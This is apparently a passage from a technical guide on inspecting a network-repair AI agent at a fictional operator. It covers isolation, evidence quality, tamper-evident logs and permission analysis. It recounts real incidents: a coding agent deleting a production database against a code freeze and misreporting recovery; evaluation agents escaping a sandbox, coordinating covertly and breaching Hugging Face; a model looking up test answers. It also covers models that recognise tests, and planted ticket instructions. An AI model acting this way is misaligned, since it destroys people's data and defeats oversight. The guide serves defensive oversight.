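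According to SaaStr, the biggest problem was that Replit apps used one database for both development and live data, which SaaStr hadn't realised. Lemkin had declared a code freeze and repeated the instruction eleven times in capital letters, but nothing outside the model enforced it.

*An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the agent also told Lemkin that restoring the data wouldn't work, but he then recovered it himself. After an incident, staff should check the backups directly rather than rely on the agent's account of them.

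Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never have been possible. The company announced automatic separation of development and production databases, better recovery tools and a mode for planning with the agent without letting it change anything. SaaStr thought the separation would have prevented the deletion, but doubted that the planning mode would enforce a code freeze.

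Replit's *Development and production*, the current documentation, states that the agent can't modify the production database. For most apps, it can read the live data through a read-only copy. Some details in the documentation would help an inspector of any system:

- Both environments use a setting called `DATABASE_URL`, with a different value in each. An inspector has to compare the values, because the name is the same.
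- A setting that reads `REPLIT_ENVIRONMENT=production` can appear in the development workspace. It describes Replit's own platform and doesn't mean that the workspace uses the live database.
- On Replit's older system, copying an app also copied its database address, so the original and the copy shared one database. Replit shut down these shared databases on 8 June 2026, almost 11 months after the deletion.
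- When a user publishes an app, changes to the structure of the development database also apply to the live one. Replit flags changes that could remove data, lets the user test them on a temporary copy, and waits for approval.

Even when test and production are separate, work done with the agent reaches the live database through publishing, so that step needs its own controls.

### The OpenAI evaluation that reached outside systems, July 2026

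Replit had no barrier between its two environments, whereas OpenAI's agents got through a barrier that the company had tested. OpenAI was measuring how well several models could carry out cyberattacks, with some of their usual safeguards turned off. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) described the environment as highly isolated, with network access only for installing software packages through an internal service.

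The agents exploited previously unknown flaws in that service to reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face's systems and later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

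OpenAI had earlier warnings. It acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but on-call staff decided the evaluation didn't need to stop. In early July, agent activity caused an outage of the package service. OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed its cyber evaluations, and agents regained internet access on 8 July. On 20 July, the company connected the activity to the Hugging Face break-in.

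OpenAI has since announced more isolated sandboxes and continuous testing of their boundaries. It also says it has built network controls so that one compromised workload or supporting service doesn't by itself give access to the internet or other internal networks. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI's own statements are the basis for this account, because METR's investigation didn't cover the company's remediation.

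Tarnbrook's agent repairs ports and has no instruction to attack anything, so a similar escape is much less likely, but the incident is still relevant to its inspector for two reasons. First, any service the lab can reach is part of the boundary, even if it only delivers software updates, so the inspector should list every such service and find out what else each one can reach. Second, a negative test covers only the routes that someone thought to try, so the boundary may have a flaw that testing missed. If it does, a second barrier, such as having the live network reject every lab credential, may still protect that network.

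Simpler failures may be more relevant to most operators. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) describes other cases from the same summer, involving models from Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot AI. An unintended opening, such as internet access or a configuration error, caused several of the summer's cases. Moonshot's Kimi K3, for example, used an unintended internet connection to look up answers to its test.

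### Isolation and realism

The simplest way to isolate a lab is to give it nothing from the live network, but the lab may then differ so much from that network that good test results mean little. In an example from fault diagnosis, Tseng and colleagues wrote 200 scenarios with trouble tickets and tested three agents on them. All three did very well when the ticket accurately described a real fault. In the 72 scenarios where the network was healthy and the ticket was wrong, one agent reported a fault 24% of the time and another 11%.

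Agents handled confident but mistaken tickets about as well as accurate ones, but did much worse with vague tickets that contained little they could check. If every trial in Tarnbrook's lab starts with a broken port and a clear ticket, the results won't show how often the agent would reset a healthy port after a vague complaint such as "the internet is funny again". Tarnbrook could test with old tickets, with customers' details removed, and include cases with no fault.

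The software around the model also has to match between test and production. After its incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure during such evaluations. The rate of compromise could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the software and instructions of production ChatGPT. A Tarnbrook trial with the usual prompt and checks removed therefore wouldn't predict how the live agent behaves, nor would a good result from the live configuration show that the stripped-down copy is safe.

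#### Models that recognise a test

A model may recognize even a realistic lab as a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models which of 746 transcripts came from tests and which came from ordinary use. They scored the answers with AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect discrimination. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model scored highest.

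These scores measure what a model can do when someone asks it directly. Li and colleagues treat them as an upper limit on what models would notice without being asked, provided the models answer honestly. The transcripts came from chat and coding, so scores for network faults could differ.

Models may behave differently when they recognise a test. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's tendency to say that it was being tested. In some cases, this made the model more likely to misbehave in scenarios designed to tempt it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also warn that agents may change their behaviour during evaluations.

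Transformer, an AI news site, reports that Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release in September. Apollo concluded that the low rate of misbehaviour was not substantial evidence either way, because the model so often recognised the tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly cautions that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings.

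This weakens evidence about the model's behaviour much more than evidence about the barriers. A firewall blocks a connection whether or not the model treats the situation as a test, and an inspector can attempt the connection with a short script, without the model. But if Tarnbrook cites 500 lab trials without a harmful request as a reason to relax its approval gate, the inspector should ask how closely those trials resembled real work.

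Tarnbrook can remove some obvious clues that the agent is working in a lab, such as a switch called `lab-sw-3` or a ticket from "Test Customer". Realistic names that don't occur in the live inventory reveal less. Engineers still need to know which network they are using, so the lab label can appear on their screens and in the tool server's settings but not in the text sent to the model.

Shadow running avoids most of the problem because the faults and tickets are real. Tarnbrook's agent handles about 20 faults a day, so a 30-day shadow run would cover 600. Even if engineers judged none of the 600 proposals harmful, the true rate of harmful proposals could be as high as about 0.5% (3 ÷ 600, a standard approximation for 95% confidence). At 20 repairs a day, this would mean one harmful change every ten days. The estimate assumes that the faults are independent and typical of future ones, and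 that engineers recognise harmful proposals.

### Promotion to production

Promotion means moving a tested version into live use. A change to an agent's prompt or to a tool's description can alter its behaviour as much as a change to its code, so a release record should list every promoted item and its exact version. A hash is the best identifier for files.

| Item | Does it move to production? | How to confirm what is running |
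|---|---|---|
| Agent software and tool server | Yes | Compare the hash of the running program with the release record |
| Prompt and repair guides | Yes | Capture a live request to the model and compare the text |
| Tool descriptions and schemas | Yes | Export the list from the live tool server |
| Allowlist, gate rules and limits | Yes | Ask the running process which rules it has loaded |
| Interface templates | Yes | Compare hashes |
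| Model | Usually by name, from a supplier | Check the version reported with each response |
| Credentials, inventory and network addresses | No; each environment has its own | Test them on the live side |

The last row covers settings that exist only in production, so the lab can't test them. After each promotion, someone should repeat a few basic checks in production, such as confirming that the agent's credential fails on a core router.

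A version name may not be enough to identify a program or model. Teams often label a build "latest" or "stable" and later move that label to a newer one. A supplier may also update the model behind a general name. Tarnbrook should request a dated model version where the supplier offers one, and repeat its tests when that version changes.

#### Who signs

The engineer who built the release shouldn't approve it alone. At Tarnbrook, a second engineer could sign the test results and the agent's operational owner could sign the release. *Aether* describes a similar sequence for network changes, in which staff define a test plan for everything the change affects and a change board reviews the results and documents before approving deployment. The signatures should cover the hashes, or someone could replace a file after approval.

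The deployment software should reject anything that doesn't match the signed record. To test this, someone can change one character in an approved template and try to deploy it to a spare server through the pipeline. Neither the agent nor the pipeline should have access to the signing keys.

The joint guidance recommends increasing an agent's access and autonomy in phases and keeping earlier versions so staff can return to one that behaved well. Tarnbrook could start with the shadow run, then have an engineer approve every repair, and only later allow standing approvals. Each phase changes the agent's effective permission, so each needs its own release record and signature.

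The inspector should also check the live environment for changes that are missing from the lab. If an engineer fixes an urgent fault directly on the live server, the lab still has the old version. The next release starts from that version and may undo the fix.

At Tarnbrook, every file on the live server matches the release signed on 3 November, which includes the repaired approval gate. But the gate's process has been running since 9 October, and it reads its rules only when it starts. The faulty gate is therefore still in force, and one approval still works on every switch.

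## How the controls are proved

Tarnbrook's staff tell the inspector that they repaired the approval gate on 3 November. As proof, they provide the written policy, a screenshot of the new rule and an export of the settings file. All three are genuine, but the gate still accepts one approval for every switch because nobody has restarted its process.

### What each kind of evidence establishes

The table applies six kinds of evidence to that gate, in roughly rising order of strength.

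| Evidence | What it establishes at Tarnbrook | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Policy document | Managers decided that the gate must compare devices | Whether any software does so |
| Screenshot | A screen displayed the repaired rule at some moment | Which server it was, when, and whether anyone edited the picture |
| Exported configuration | The settings file contains the repaired rule | Whether the running process has loaded the file |
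| Live query by the inspector | The running gate lists the old rules | Whether the gate applies its rules correctly |
| Negative test | The gate allows an approved change on the wrong switch today | What it did last month, and how it treats other requests |
| Logs over a period | Which changes ran in October and November, and under which approvals | Events that no log recorded, and requests that nobody made |

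The first three rows suggest that the gate works, and an inspector who stopped there would pass it. PCAOB's *AS 1105*, a standard for auditors of US listed companies, gives reasons for preferring the later rows. Evidence that auditors obtain directly is more reliable than evidence they get through someone else, and originals are more reliable than copies. Collecting more poor evidence doesn't make up for its quality, so ten screenshots of the settings page are little better than one. The standard covers financial audits, so an inspector of networks can use its reasoning but can't cite it as a criterion.

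A screenshot is much better evidence, and nearly equivalent to a live query, if the inspector chooses the command, watches a member of staff run it, and sees the server's name and the time in the same output.

The last two rows, the negative test and the logs, cover different periods. The negative test is the best evidence of what the gate does now, but it doesn't show what the gate did in October. The logs cover October, but if nobody sent a request for the wrong switch that month, clean logs don't show that the gate would have refused one.

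The negative test has to go through the live gate, since someone may have restarted the lab copy. Tarnbrook can do this safely by adding two spare switches that serve no customers to the live inventory, approving a change on one and requesting the same change on the other.

### Examine, interview and test

SP 800-53A, the companion to NIST's control catalogue, sets out how to assess each control. NIST (2022) released the current revision to match the catalogue's fifth edition. It uses three methods, called examine, interview and test. *Assessing Security Requirements for Controlled Unclassified Information* (Ross and Pillitteri, 2024), a guide derived from SP 800-53A, defines them. Examining means reviewing or analysing documents, mechanisms or activities. Interviewing means discussing them with the people involved. Testing means exercising a mechanism under specified conditions and comparing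 its actual behaviour with what it should do.

For CM-5, the control on who may change a system, the guide has the assessor check separately whether the organisation has defined, approved and enforced its restrictions. The methods give these results for Tarnbrook's gate:

| Method | What the inspector does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Examine | Reads the policy, the signed release and the exported rules, then queries the running gate | Tarnbrook defined and approved the restriction, but the gate is running older rules |
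| Interview | Asks the engineer who deployed the repair and the engineer on call | Both believe the repair is in force, and neither knows that the gate needs a restart |
| Test | Requests an approved change on the wrong switch | The change runs, so Tarnbrook doesn't enforce the restriction |

The interviews produced a false belief about the gate. Errors like this are why the PCAOB standard doesn't accept inquiry alone as support for a conclusion about a control. The interviews also explained the fault. If neither engineer knows that the gate needs a restart, the next repair will probably fail in the same way.

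An assessor records each result as "satisfied" or "other than satisfied". According to Ross and Pillitteri, "other than satisfied" can also mean that the assessor couldn't get enough information. Readers of the report would need to know whether that happened or the gate failed its test, because a failed gate needs repair, but the assessor has to return to test one that nobody could test.

Examining a control can also involve very different amounts of work. NIST's *Assessment Cases Overview*, written for an older edition of the catalogue, grades the depth of an examination from a high-level look for obvious errors to a thorough analysis, and separately grades how large a sample it covers. It also suggests starting with the controls whose results later assessments depend on. For an agent, this means checking the logs and clocks before using them to judge anything else.

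### Reconstructing one change

The claim "someone approves every change" is too vague to check. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, argues that a claim about an agent needs four things before anyone looks at the evidence: a policy and its version, the actions and period the claim covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and a rule for deciding whether it holds. For Tarnbrook, the claim might be that every template change `agent-link` made from 1 to 30 November matched the device, port and settings in a change record approved beforehand, under version 4 of the change policy.

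To check one such change, the inspector compares the change record with four other records.

| Record | Who or what writes it | Entry for this change |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's trace | The software around the model | Run 8812, call 5: `apply_template`, switch 0417, port 14, `business-1g` |
| Tool server's log | The tool server | Run 8812, call 5; change record 20417; switch 0417, port 14; hash of the settings; `agent-link`, session 731 |
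| Command log | The login system | `agent-link`, from the tool server's address; switch 0417, session 731; the commands or operations |
| Commit history | The switch | Two commits by `agent-link`, session 731; port 14's settings before and after |

The run and call numbers connect the agent's trace to the tool server's log. The session number connects that log to the login system and the switch. Switches may reuse session numbers, so the device and date have to match too. The change record's number links to the approval. The inspector then compares the settings the switch received with the approved ones, because the number can be correct even when the settings are wrong.

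The two commits are the provisional change and its confirmation. A restoration instead of the confirmation would mean that the switch had rolled back the repair.

These identifiers exist only if Tarnbrook arranged for them. Some devices record no session number in their commit history, and some send the login system a full record of typed commands but only the start and end of a NETCONF session. Making one harmless change in the lab shows which links are available, so Tarnbrook can find any gaps before an outage.

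The four records are independent only if different people control them. If one administrator can edit all four, their agreement is much weaker evidence than it appears.

#### What a missing link means

A gap has several possible causes, and the inspector shouldn't assume the worst one.

| What the inspector finds | Possible causes |
|---|---|
| A commit by `agent-link`, but nothing in the tool server's log | Someone used the credential by another route, or the tool server lost the entry |
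| An entry in the tool server's log, but no commit | The switch refused the change, or the server logged a request that it never sent |
| An entry in the tool server's log, but no agent trace | Another program used the agent's token, or the agent's software didn't save the trace |
| A commit, but nothing in the command log | The switch couldn't reach the login system, or doesn't send it records of this kind |
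| A commit, but no change record | The gate failed, someone bypassed it, or the change system lost the record |

Suppose the tool server logged 431 template changes in November, but the switches' histories contain 433 made with the `agent-link` credential. One of the extra two came from an engineer's laptop, and the change system's records for that day are complete but contain no approval for it. That one change makes the claim false, even if the other 432 are in order. Whoever used the credential is at fault, and the agent may not have been involved.

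The other extra change occurred while the change system was moving to new storage and lost two hours of records, so the change may have been approved. Zhao would call this case undecidable and report the lost records as a separate failing. Zhao describes a similar problem in an invented example, where the mail gateway has four messages and the log of an agent that sends email has three. People may also use the agent's account, so nobody can tell who sent the fourth message. Tarnbrook would have had the same problem with `netadmin`.

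The inspector has to compare the records in both directions. Checking only that each change in the tool server's log appeared on the switches would have found all 431 logged changes but missed the two changes on the switches that were not in the log.

### Why the agent's own log isn't enough

Zhao gives a short proof that an agent's own records can't establish that it always followed a policy. Suppose that in one version of November, the agent made changes *a* and *b*, both with approval. In another version, it also made change *c* without approval and left it out of its log. The two logs are identical, so an inspector who reads only the log must reach the same verdict in both cases. Ruling that the agent complied, or that it didn't, would be wrong in one of them, so the inspector can only conclude that the log is insufficient to decide. Signing the log doesn't help, because the signature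 is valid in both versions.

The argument depends on the assumption that the agent or its team could leave an entry out. That is reasonable if the agent has a command shell and reads text written by customers, since the text could contain a planted instruction to delete a line. This risk is also why the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend several independent monitoring systems that check agents' reports against system logs. They also advise against giving agents write access to logs.

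*Hearsay* (2026) describes one way to keep a record outside the agent's software. The software has to call the model and act on its environment, so a separate process can record events at those points. Comparing this record with the agent's own can then show omissions, which appear only in the outside record, and inventions or rewrites, which appear only in the agent's. Zhao reports a test with 28 planted omissions and fabrications, in which a hash chain over the agent software's own log detected none and the outside record exposed all 28.

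*Hearsay* also warns that most of what examiners cite from the outside record is the agent's own words. If the model wrote "the errors on port 14 have cleared", the record proves only that the model wrote this. The port's counters, in the tool server's log, show whether the errors cleared.

An inspector can have a tester use the agent's account on a lab copy to try to add, edit and delete an entry in the tool server's log. All three attempts should fail. Some log collectors accept messages from any machine that can reach them, so the tester should also send the collector a false entry under the tool server's name.

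#### Hash chains

A hash chain makes later edits visible. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that authorises agents' actions from a separate machine, each row's hash covers the previous row's hash, the row's sequence number and its contents:

hᵢ = SHA-256(hᵢ₋₁, i, contentsᵢ)

If someone edits row 200 of a hash-chained log, the row's hash no longer matches, and correcting that hash breaks row 201. However, a person who controls the whole log can recalculate every row after the edit. Deleting rows from the end is even easier, because the remaining rows still form a valid chain, as *BioFirewall* (2026), a paper on screening AI-designed genetic sequences, points out. Detecting either change requires someone outside the operator's control to hold a recent hash and the number of entries.

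| What someone does to the log | Chain alone | Chain with hash and count held outside | Comparison with the switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits one old entry without recalculating the chain | Detects | Detects | Detects if the switch records that detail |
| Deletes the last 50 entries | Misses | Detects | Detects |
| Rewrites the log and recalculates the chain | Misses | Detects | Detects if the switch records what changed |
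| Never writes an entry | Misses | Misses | Detects |

The outside copy protects only the entries that existed when it was made. If Tarnbrook sends the hash out once a day, an administrator could still rewrite that day's entries before the hash goes out. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that an append-only log within the operator's own domain may reveal tampering, but an outsider still has to trust the operator.

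Suppliers' descriptions tend to obscure the last row. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which combines hash chains with a copy on a blockchain, states that completeness is not one of its goals. The system protects the events it receives but doesn't guarantee that it receives them all. An inspector who reads "tamper-proof audit trail" in a brochure should ask which record of the agent's actions comes from a source other than the agent.

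#### Clocks and retention

To check that an approval came before a change, the inspector may have to compare times from two clocks. If each could be wrong by up to five seconds, the inspector can be sure of the order only when the recorded times are more than ten seconds apart. Time zones cause larger errors. Under Ross and Pillitteri's guide, audit records should use Coordinated Universal Time, keep a fixed offset from it or state the offset. A switch that records local time without an offset will use 01:30 for two moments an hour apart on the night the clocks go back. The inspector can query every system's time at once and compare the results. Records should be matched by their identifiers first, with times used only as a check.

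The inspector can reconstruct a change only while every record of it survives, so the shortest retention period sets the limit. Suppose Tarnbrook keeps command logs for 13 months, the tool server's log for 90 days and agent traces for 30 days. A change can then be fully reconstructed for only 30 days. The switches may keep their histories for even less time. If a switch keeps its last 50 commits and the agent repairs one faulty port twice a day, with two commits each time, the history lasts less than 13 days. Tarnbrook should copy the histories to a central store before the switches overwrite them.

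Longer retention conflicts with privacy, since traces contain customers' tickets. The system in *aiAuthZ* erases the encrypted contents of old entries but keeps the rows. Each row's hash covers a fingerprint of the contents, so the hash chain still verifies. An inspector can prove that the gate allowed a request last year but can no longer read the ticket behind it.

Logging can also fail completely, for example when a disk fills up. Ross and Pillitteri's guide includes a check that the right people receive an alert within a set time. The inspector can have someone stop the lab tool server's log, see who is alerted and how quickly, and then request a change to see whether it goes through. For Tarnbrook's agent, refusing the change seems better, because an engineer can do the repair instead and an unlogged change is hard to account for later.

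### What a clean sample proves

A program can compare all 433 changes with their change records, so that check doesn't need a sample. A person has to do other checks, such as reading the ticket and the port's counters to judge whether the repair suited the fault. For these, the inspector takes a sample and needs to know how much a sample with no problems shows about the rest of the changes.

Suppose a share *p* of all repairs is faulty. One repair chosen at random is sound with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* of them are all sound with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a completely clean sample would occur only 5% of the time:

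(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Random cases, all clean | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 25 | 11.3% |
| 59 | 4.95% |
| 240 | 1.24% |
| 299 | just under 1% |

A sample with no faulty changes must include at least 59 changes to support a claim that the fault rate is below 5%. If one of the 59 is faulty, the upper bound on the rate rises to about 7.8%. A claim about *every* change is disproved by one confirmed exception, whatever the bound.

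The formula works only for a random sample. The PCAOB standard doesn't allow an auditor to project results from hand-picked items to the rest, and the same limit applies to 59 repairs selected by Tarnbrook's staff. The inspector should use random numbers to draw the sample from the switches' histories, because a sample drawn from the tool server's log would exclude any changes missing from that log. Hand-picked cases are still worth adding to look for faults. For example, the inspector might check every repair made during an outage, when faults are more likely, and report those results separately.

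Repeating a test can also inflate *n*. A gate that runs fixed code returns the same result for the same request, so 59 identical negative tests count as one case.

#### Two bounds for 0 failures in 240

In NetInjectBench, the approval gate allowed no unsafe actions in 240 attack cases. The formula above gives an upper bound of 1.24%, but Shayoni and colleagues report 1.58%. They used the Wilson interval, a standard approximation for proportions. With no failures, its upper end simplifies to

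z² ÷ (n + z²) = 3.84 ÷ 243.84 = 1.58%

where z = 1.96 for a two-sided 95% interval. A two-sided interval leaves 2.5% of the probability at each end, whereas the one-sided bound puts the whole 5% at the top. Replacing 0.05 with 0.025 in the first formula gives 1.53%, so nearly all the difference comes from that choice. Either figure is legitimate if the report states which one it is.

Both figures are probably too optimistic, because the 240 cases came from only 80 scenarios and three models. If a scenario that defeats the gate with one model tends to defeat it with the others, the number of independent cases is closer to 80, and the one-sided bound is 3.7%. The researchers also wrote the scenarios themselves, so they aren't a random sample of the attacks an operator would face.

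The calculation does not cover an attacker who adapts. Suppose the gate mishandles one device-name format that appears in 1% of requests. A random test of 240 requests has a 9% chance of missing it (0.99²⁴⁰), but an attacker who discovers the format will use it in every request, and the gate will fail each time. Even an attacker who only repeats random attempts has a 71% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts if the true failure rate is 1.24%. A clean sample is therefore good evidence about ordinary work, but the inspector learns more about attacks by reading the gate's code and changing one detail of a request at a time.

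### Comparing signed snapshots

All the evidence so far ages. An inspector who visits in December can't know whether someone widened the agent's permissions in January, so Tarnbrook needs a routine check for drift. NIST (2016) describes automated assessments as tests that compare a desired state with the actual one. For an agent, it could work like this:

1. After each approved release, a separate program records the live settings: the tool list, the rules the gate has loaded, the limits, the rights of `agent-link` on a switch and on a router, and the routes from the tool server.
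2. It puts them in a fixed order, removes values that always change, such as uptime, and signs the result. The approver signs this first snapshot as the baseline.
3. Every night it takes and signs a new snapshot and compares it with the baseline.
4. It looks for an approved change record that explains each difference, and alerts the agent's owner if there is none.

Run against Tarnbrook's live server, the comparison would have found the stale gate on the first night:

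```text
                     baseline       tonight
gate rules, file     c41e           c41e
gate rules, loaded   c41e           7b09
gate started         after 3 Nov    9 Oct
```

A program that compared only the files would have reported no drift. Who took the baseline also matters. If someone had generated it from the live gate on 3 November without checking it against the release, the old rules would have become the approved ones. The signature proves who took a snapshot and that nobody has altered it since, but not that its contents are right.

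Neither the agent nor the engineers who maintain it should hold the signing key. The collecting program needs only read access, but it reads sensitive settings from many systems, so its credential should also be inspected.

Nightly snapshots often miss short changes. If an engineer widens `agent-link` for three hours at a random time, a nightly snapshot has a one in eight chance of catching it. Logs of permission changes record what the snapshots miss, and the joint guidance recommends auditing them regularly for drift. The inspector should also read the baseline's change history, because a team that receives too many alerts may start accepting every difference as the new baseline, which stops the alerts even though nobody has approved the changes.

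To test the whole process, someone adds a harmless unapproved right to the agent's account on a spare switch that the snapshot covers. The inspector notes when the alert arrives, who receives it and what that person does.

### Agents run by a vendor

Suppose Tarnbrook replaces its agent with one that a vendor runs on its own servers. The inspector asks to see the gate's rules, and the vendor instead sends another auditor's report, often a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant describes a service company's controls and gives an opinion on them. The vendor's reluctance is understandable because its customers share the servers, and it can't let every customer's inspector into them.

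An inspector should first check what the report covers. A Type 1 report considers whether the controls were suitably designed on one date. A Type 2 report also tests whether they worked over a period, often several months to a year. If that period ended in September and the vendor changed its gate in October, the report doesn't cover the new gate. A letter from the vendor saying that nothing important has changed is no stronger evidence than the same statement made in an interview.

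These reports usually leave out much of what this inspector needs:

- Tarnbrook's own settings, such as which tools the vendor enabled for it and what rights it gave the vendor's account. The report covers the service as a whole.
- Controls that the vendor expects its customers to operate. The report often lists them, and if Tarnbrook never set them up, the auditor's opinion doesn't apply to its case.
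- Subcontractors, such as the company that supplies the model or hosts the servers. Many reports exclude their controls.
- Tests specific to agents, such as requesting an approved change on the wrong switch. An auditor may have confirmed that approvals exist without trying to misuse one.
- The underlying records. The report may state that the auditor inspected a sample of approvals and found no exceptions. If that was a random sample of 25, the failure rate could still be as high as 11%.

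Under the PCAOB standard, auditors should consider how any restrictions or disclaimers from a third party affect the reliability of its evidence, and check whether the company has modified electronic information it received from outside. The inspector should therefore get the full report, including the exceptions and exclusions, from the vendor or its auditor, and not rely on a summary that Tarnbrook's purchasing team forwarded.

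Zhao suggests that buyers ask vendors to state each claim so that it can be checked, name who writes each record, and say whether the buyer or its auditor can get that record. These terms are far easier to get before signing the contract. Tarnbrook should ask for an export of the tool server's log entries for its own devices, notice of changes to tools and models, and the right to run agreed negative tests.

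Without the vendor's help, Tarnbrook still has the login system's command log, the switches' commit histories and its own change records. The inspector can use these to check whether every change by the vendor's account was approved, but not to learn why the agent requested the change. Tarnbrook also controls that account's permissions, so its staff can create a test account with the same rights and confirm that it can't log in to a core router.

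## What the findings add up to, and what they cannot show

By the end of the inspection, Tarnbrook has a long list of findings, and most look moderate when taken one at a time.

Together, the free-text command tool, the forgotten network interface and the readable emergency password let the lab agent log in to the 40 core routers. If a tester plants "restart the core router at Ashford" in a lab ticket to see whether the agent obeys, the agent could fetch the password, log in over the forgotten interface and restart the real router.

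### Deriving the effective permission

To find such combinations, the inspector traces every route from an input to a device. An input is anything that can start the agent or influence what it does, such as an alarm, a ticket, a repair guide or a test case. Each route includes the tool the agent would call, the credential that tool uses and the network path to the device. For each route, the inspector notes which check should stop an unapproved action.

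The inspector counts a check as working only if it refused the action in a negative test, and never counts the model itself as a check. If nobody has tested a check, the inspector treats the route as open and records the check as unproven.

An action has to get past every step of a route, so the changes possible on route *r* are those that all four of these sets contain:

Pᵣ = Tᵣ ∩ Cᵣ ∩ Nᵣ ∩ Gᵣ

T is the set of changes the tool can send, C those the credential allows, N those on devices the connection can reach, and G those the working checks let through. The agent needs only one open route, so its effective permission combines them all:

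P = P₁ ∪ P₂ ∪ … ∪ Pₙ

A perfect approval gate therefore achieves little if it covers only some of the routes. Tarnbrook's allowlist and gate cover only the two approved change tools, so a call to any other tool bypasses both. The table shows the routes as the inspector found them, before any repairs.

| Route | From input to device | Why nothing stops it | What it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-text command | Ticket text, live agent, `run_command`, `netadmin` | The gate doesn't cover this tool | All 1,240 devices |
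| Pipeline job | Ticket text, live agent, `start_pipeline`, the job's own credentials | The gate doesn't cover this tool | 40 core routers |
| Relabelled router | Ticket text, live agent, `update_inventory`, then `apply_template` with `netadmin` | The allowlist trusts the inventory, and the gate ignores the device | 40 core routers |
| Wrong switch | Misread alarm, live agent, `apply_template`, `netadmin` | The gate ignores the device | 1,200 access switches |
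| Lab | Planted test ticket, test agent, free-text tool, emergency account | The lab can read the password and reach the live network | All 1,240 devices |
| Password leak | Ticket text, live agent, `get_full_config`, then `add_ticket_note` | The gate covers neither tool | Anyone who can read the ticket |

Tarnbrook's approved configuration permits two operations on access switches. The agent's effective permission is anything that `netadmin` can do on any device.

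### Ranking the repairs

The inspector can rank repairs by counting the routes each would close.

| Repair | Routes it closes | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the five undocumented tools | Free-text command, pipeline job, relabelled router, password leak | 4 |
| Repair the gate's device check and restart the gate | Relabelled router, wrong switch | 2 |
| Replace `netadmin` with `agent-link` and change the old password | Relabelled router, wrong switch; limits the free-text command to one switch | 2 |
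| Remove the lab server's second interface | Lab | 1 |
| Block the lab's access to live secrets and change the emergency password | Lab | 1 |
| Restrict the pipeline job's credentials | Pipeline job | 1 |
| Use one shared counter for the hourly cap | None | 0 |

The number of routes each fix closes is only a starting point for setting priorities. Removing the lab's interface closes one route, but that route leads to every device without approval, so Tarnbrook should do this on the first day. The shared counter closes no routes, but it cuts the number of changes the agent could make on the wrong switches from 200 an hour to 20.

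It also helps to look for the smallest set of repairs that would resolve all the findings. At Tarnbrook, staff would need to remove the undocumented tools, repair and restart the gate, and remove the lab's second interface. They could probably finish this in a day.

Most of the routes would then depend on a single barrier. An update to the tool server that restored the five tools would reopen the free-text command, the pipeline job and the password leak. The remaining repairs are worth making because they add a second barrier to most routes. The password leak would still have only one barrier, so Tarnbrook should also stop the agent's account from reading the secrets in a device's configuration.

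### Continue, reduce to read-only, or stop

The inspector recommends what should happen to the agent in the meantime, and its operational owner decides.

| Decision | When it fits |
|---|---|
| Continue | A check that passed its negative test blocks every route to an unapproved change or a leak |
| Reduce to read-only | Every open route depends on the agent's ability to make changes |
| Stop | An open route would survive the loss of write access, or staff can't stop the agent or establish what it has done |

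The test agent should stop until Tarnbrook has removed the interface and changed the emergency password. The live agent should also stop, because the password can leak even without write access. But removing the five tools may take only an afternoon, after which the live agent could return as a read-only assistant.

For that to be safe, the tool server has to log in with an account that can't change anything. If the two change tools were only hidden from the model, the server would still be using `netadmin`. While the agent is read-only, engineers will have to do the 20 or so repairs it handles each day, which is a modest amount of extra work. The agent can resume making changes once `agent-link` is in use, the repaired gate is running and the negative tests have passed on the live side.

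### What should trigger a new inspection

Any of these changes can make an earlier result out of date:

| Change | Example at Tarnbrook | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Model or its settings | The supplier retires the current version | The model evaluation and a shadow run |
| Tool | An update adds a function to the tool server | The tool export and every route through the new function |
| Credential | An engineer gives `agent-link` rights on more devices | Login and command tests, including on a device that should refuse |
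| Device class | The agent starts to manage routers at customers' premises | Access rules, templates, rollback and lab coverage |
| Autonomy level | Engineers stop approving each repair | The whole inspection, before the change takes effect |

A new component may complete a route that was previously blocked, so testing only that component isn't enough. For example, the test agent could use the lab's forgotten interface only when someone enabled a free-text tool or a shell. The inspector should therefore update the whole table of routes after each change.

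Switching to a new model doesn't widen the agent's permissions, so earlier tests of firewalls and credentials still hold. But it can change how often the agent misuses the permissions it has. Protogeros, Asadli and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-Driven Network Configuration Repair*, found that GPT-5.2 restored more broken network behaviour than GPT-5.1 (57.8% against 45.4%) but also caused more new faults (a score of 8.6% against 5.3%).

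Changing a setting can affect performance as much as changing the model. In *NetConfArena*, DeepSeek-V4-Pro passed 85.2% of tasks with its thinking mode off and 73.8% with it on. With thinking on, the model sometimes tried several actions in one turn, received an error and submitted the task without configuring anything.

Suppliers' safety scores may not show such differences. For three of the four models in *RAIL Guard*, the safety of the text they wrote poorly predicted the safety of their tool calls.

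### Wrong changes that the configuration permits

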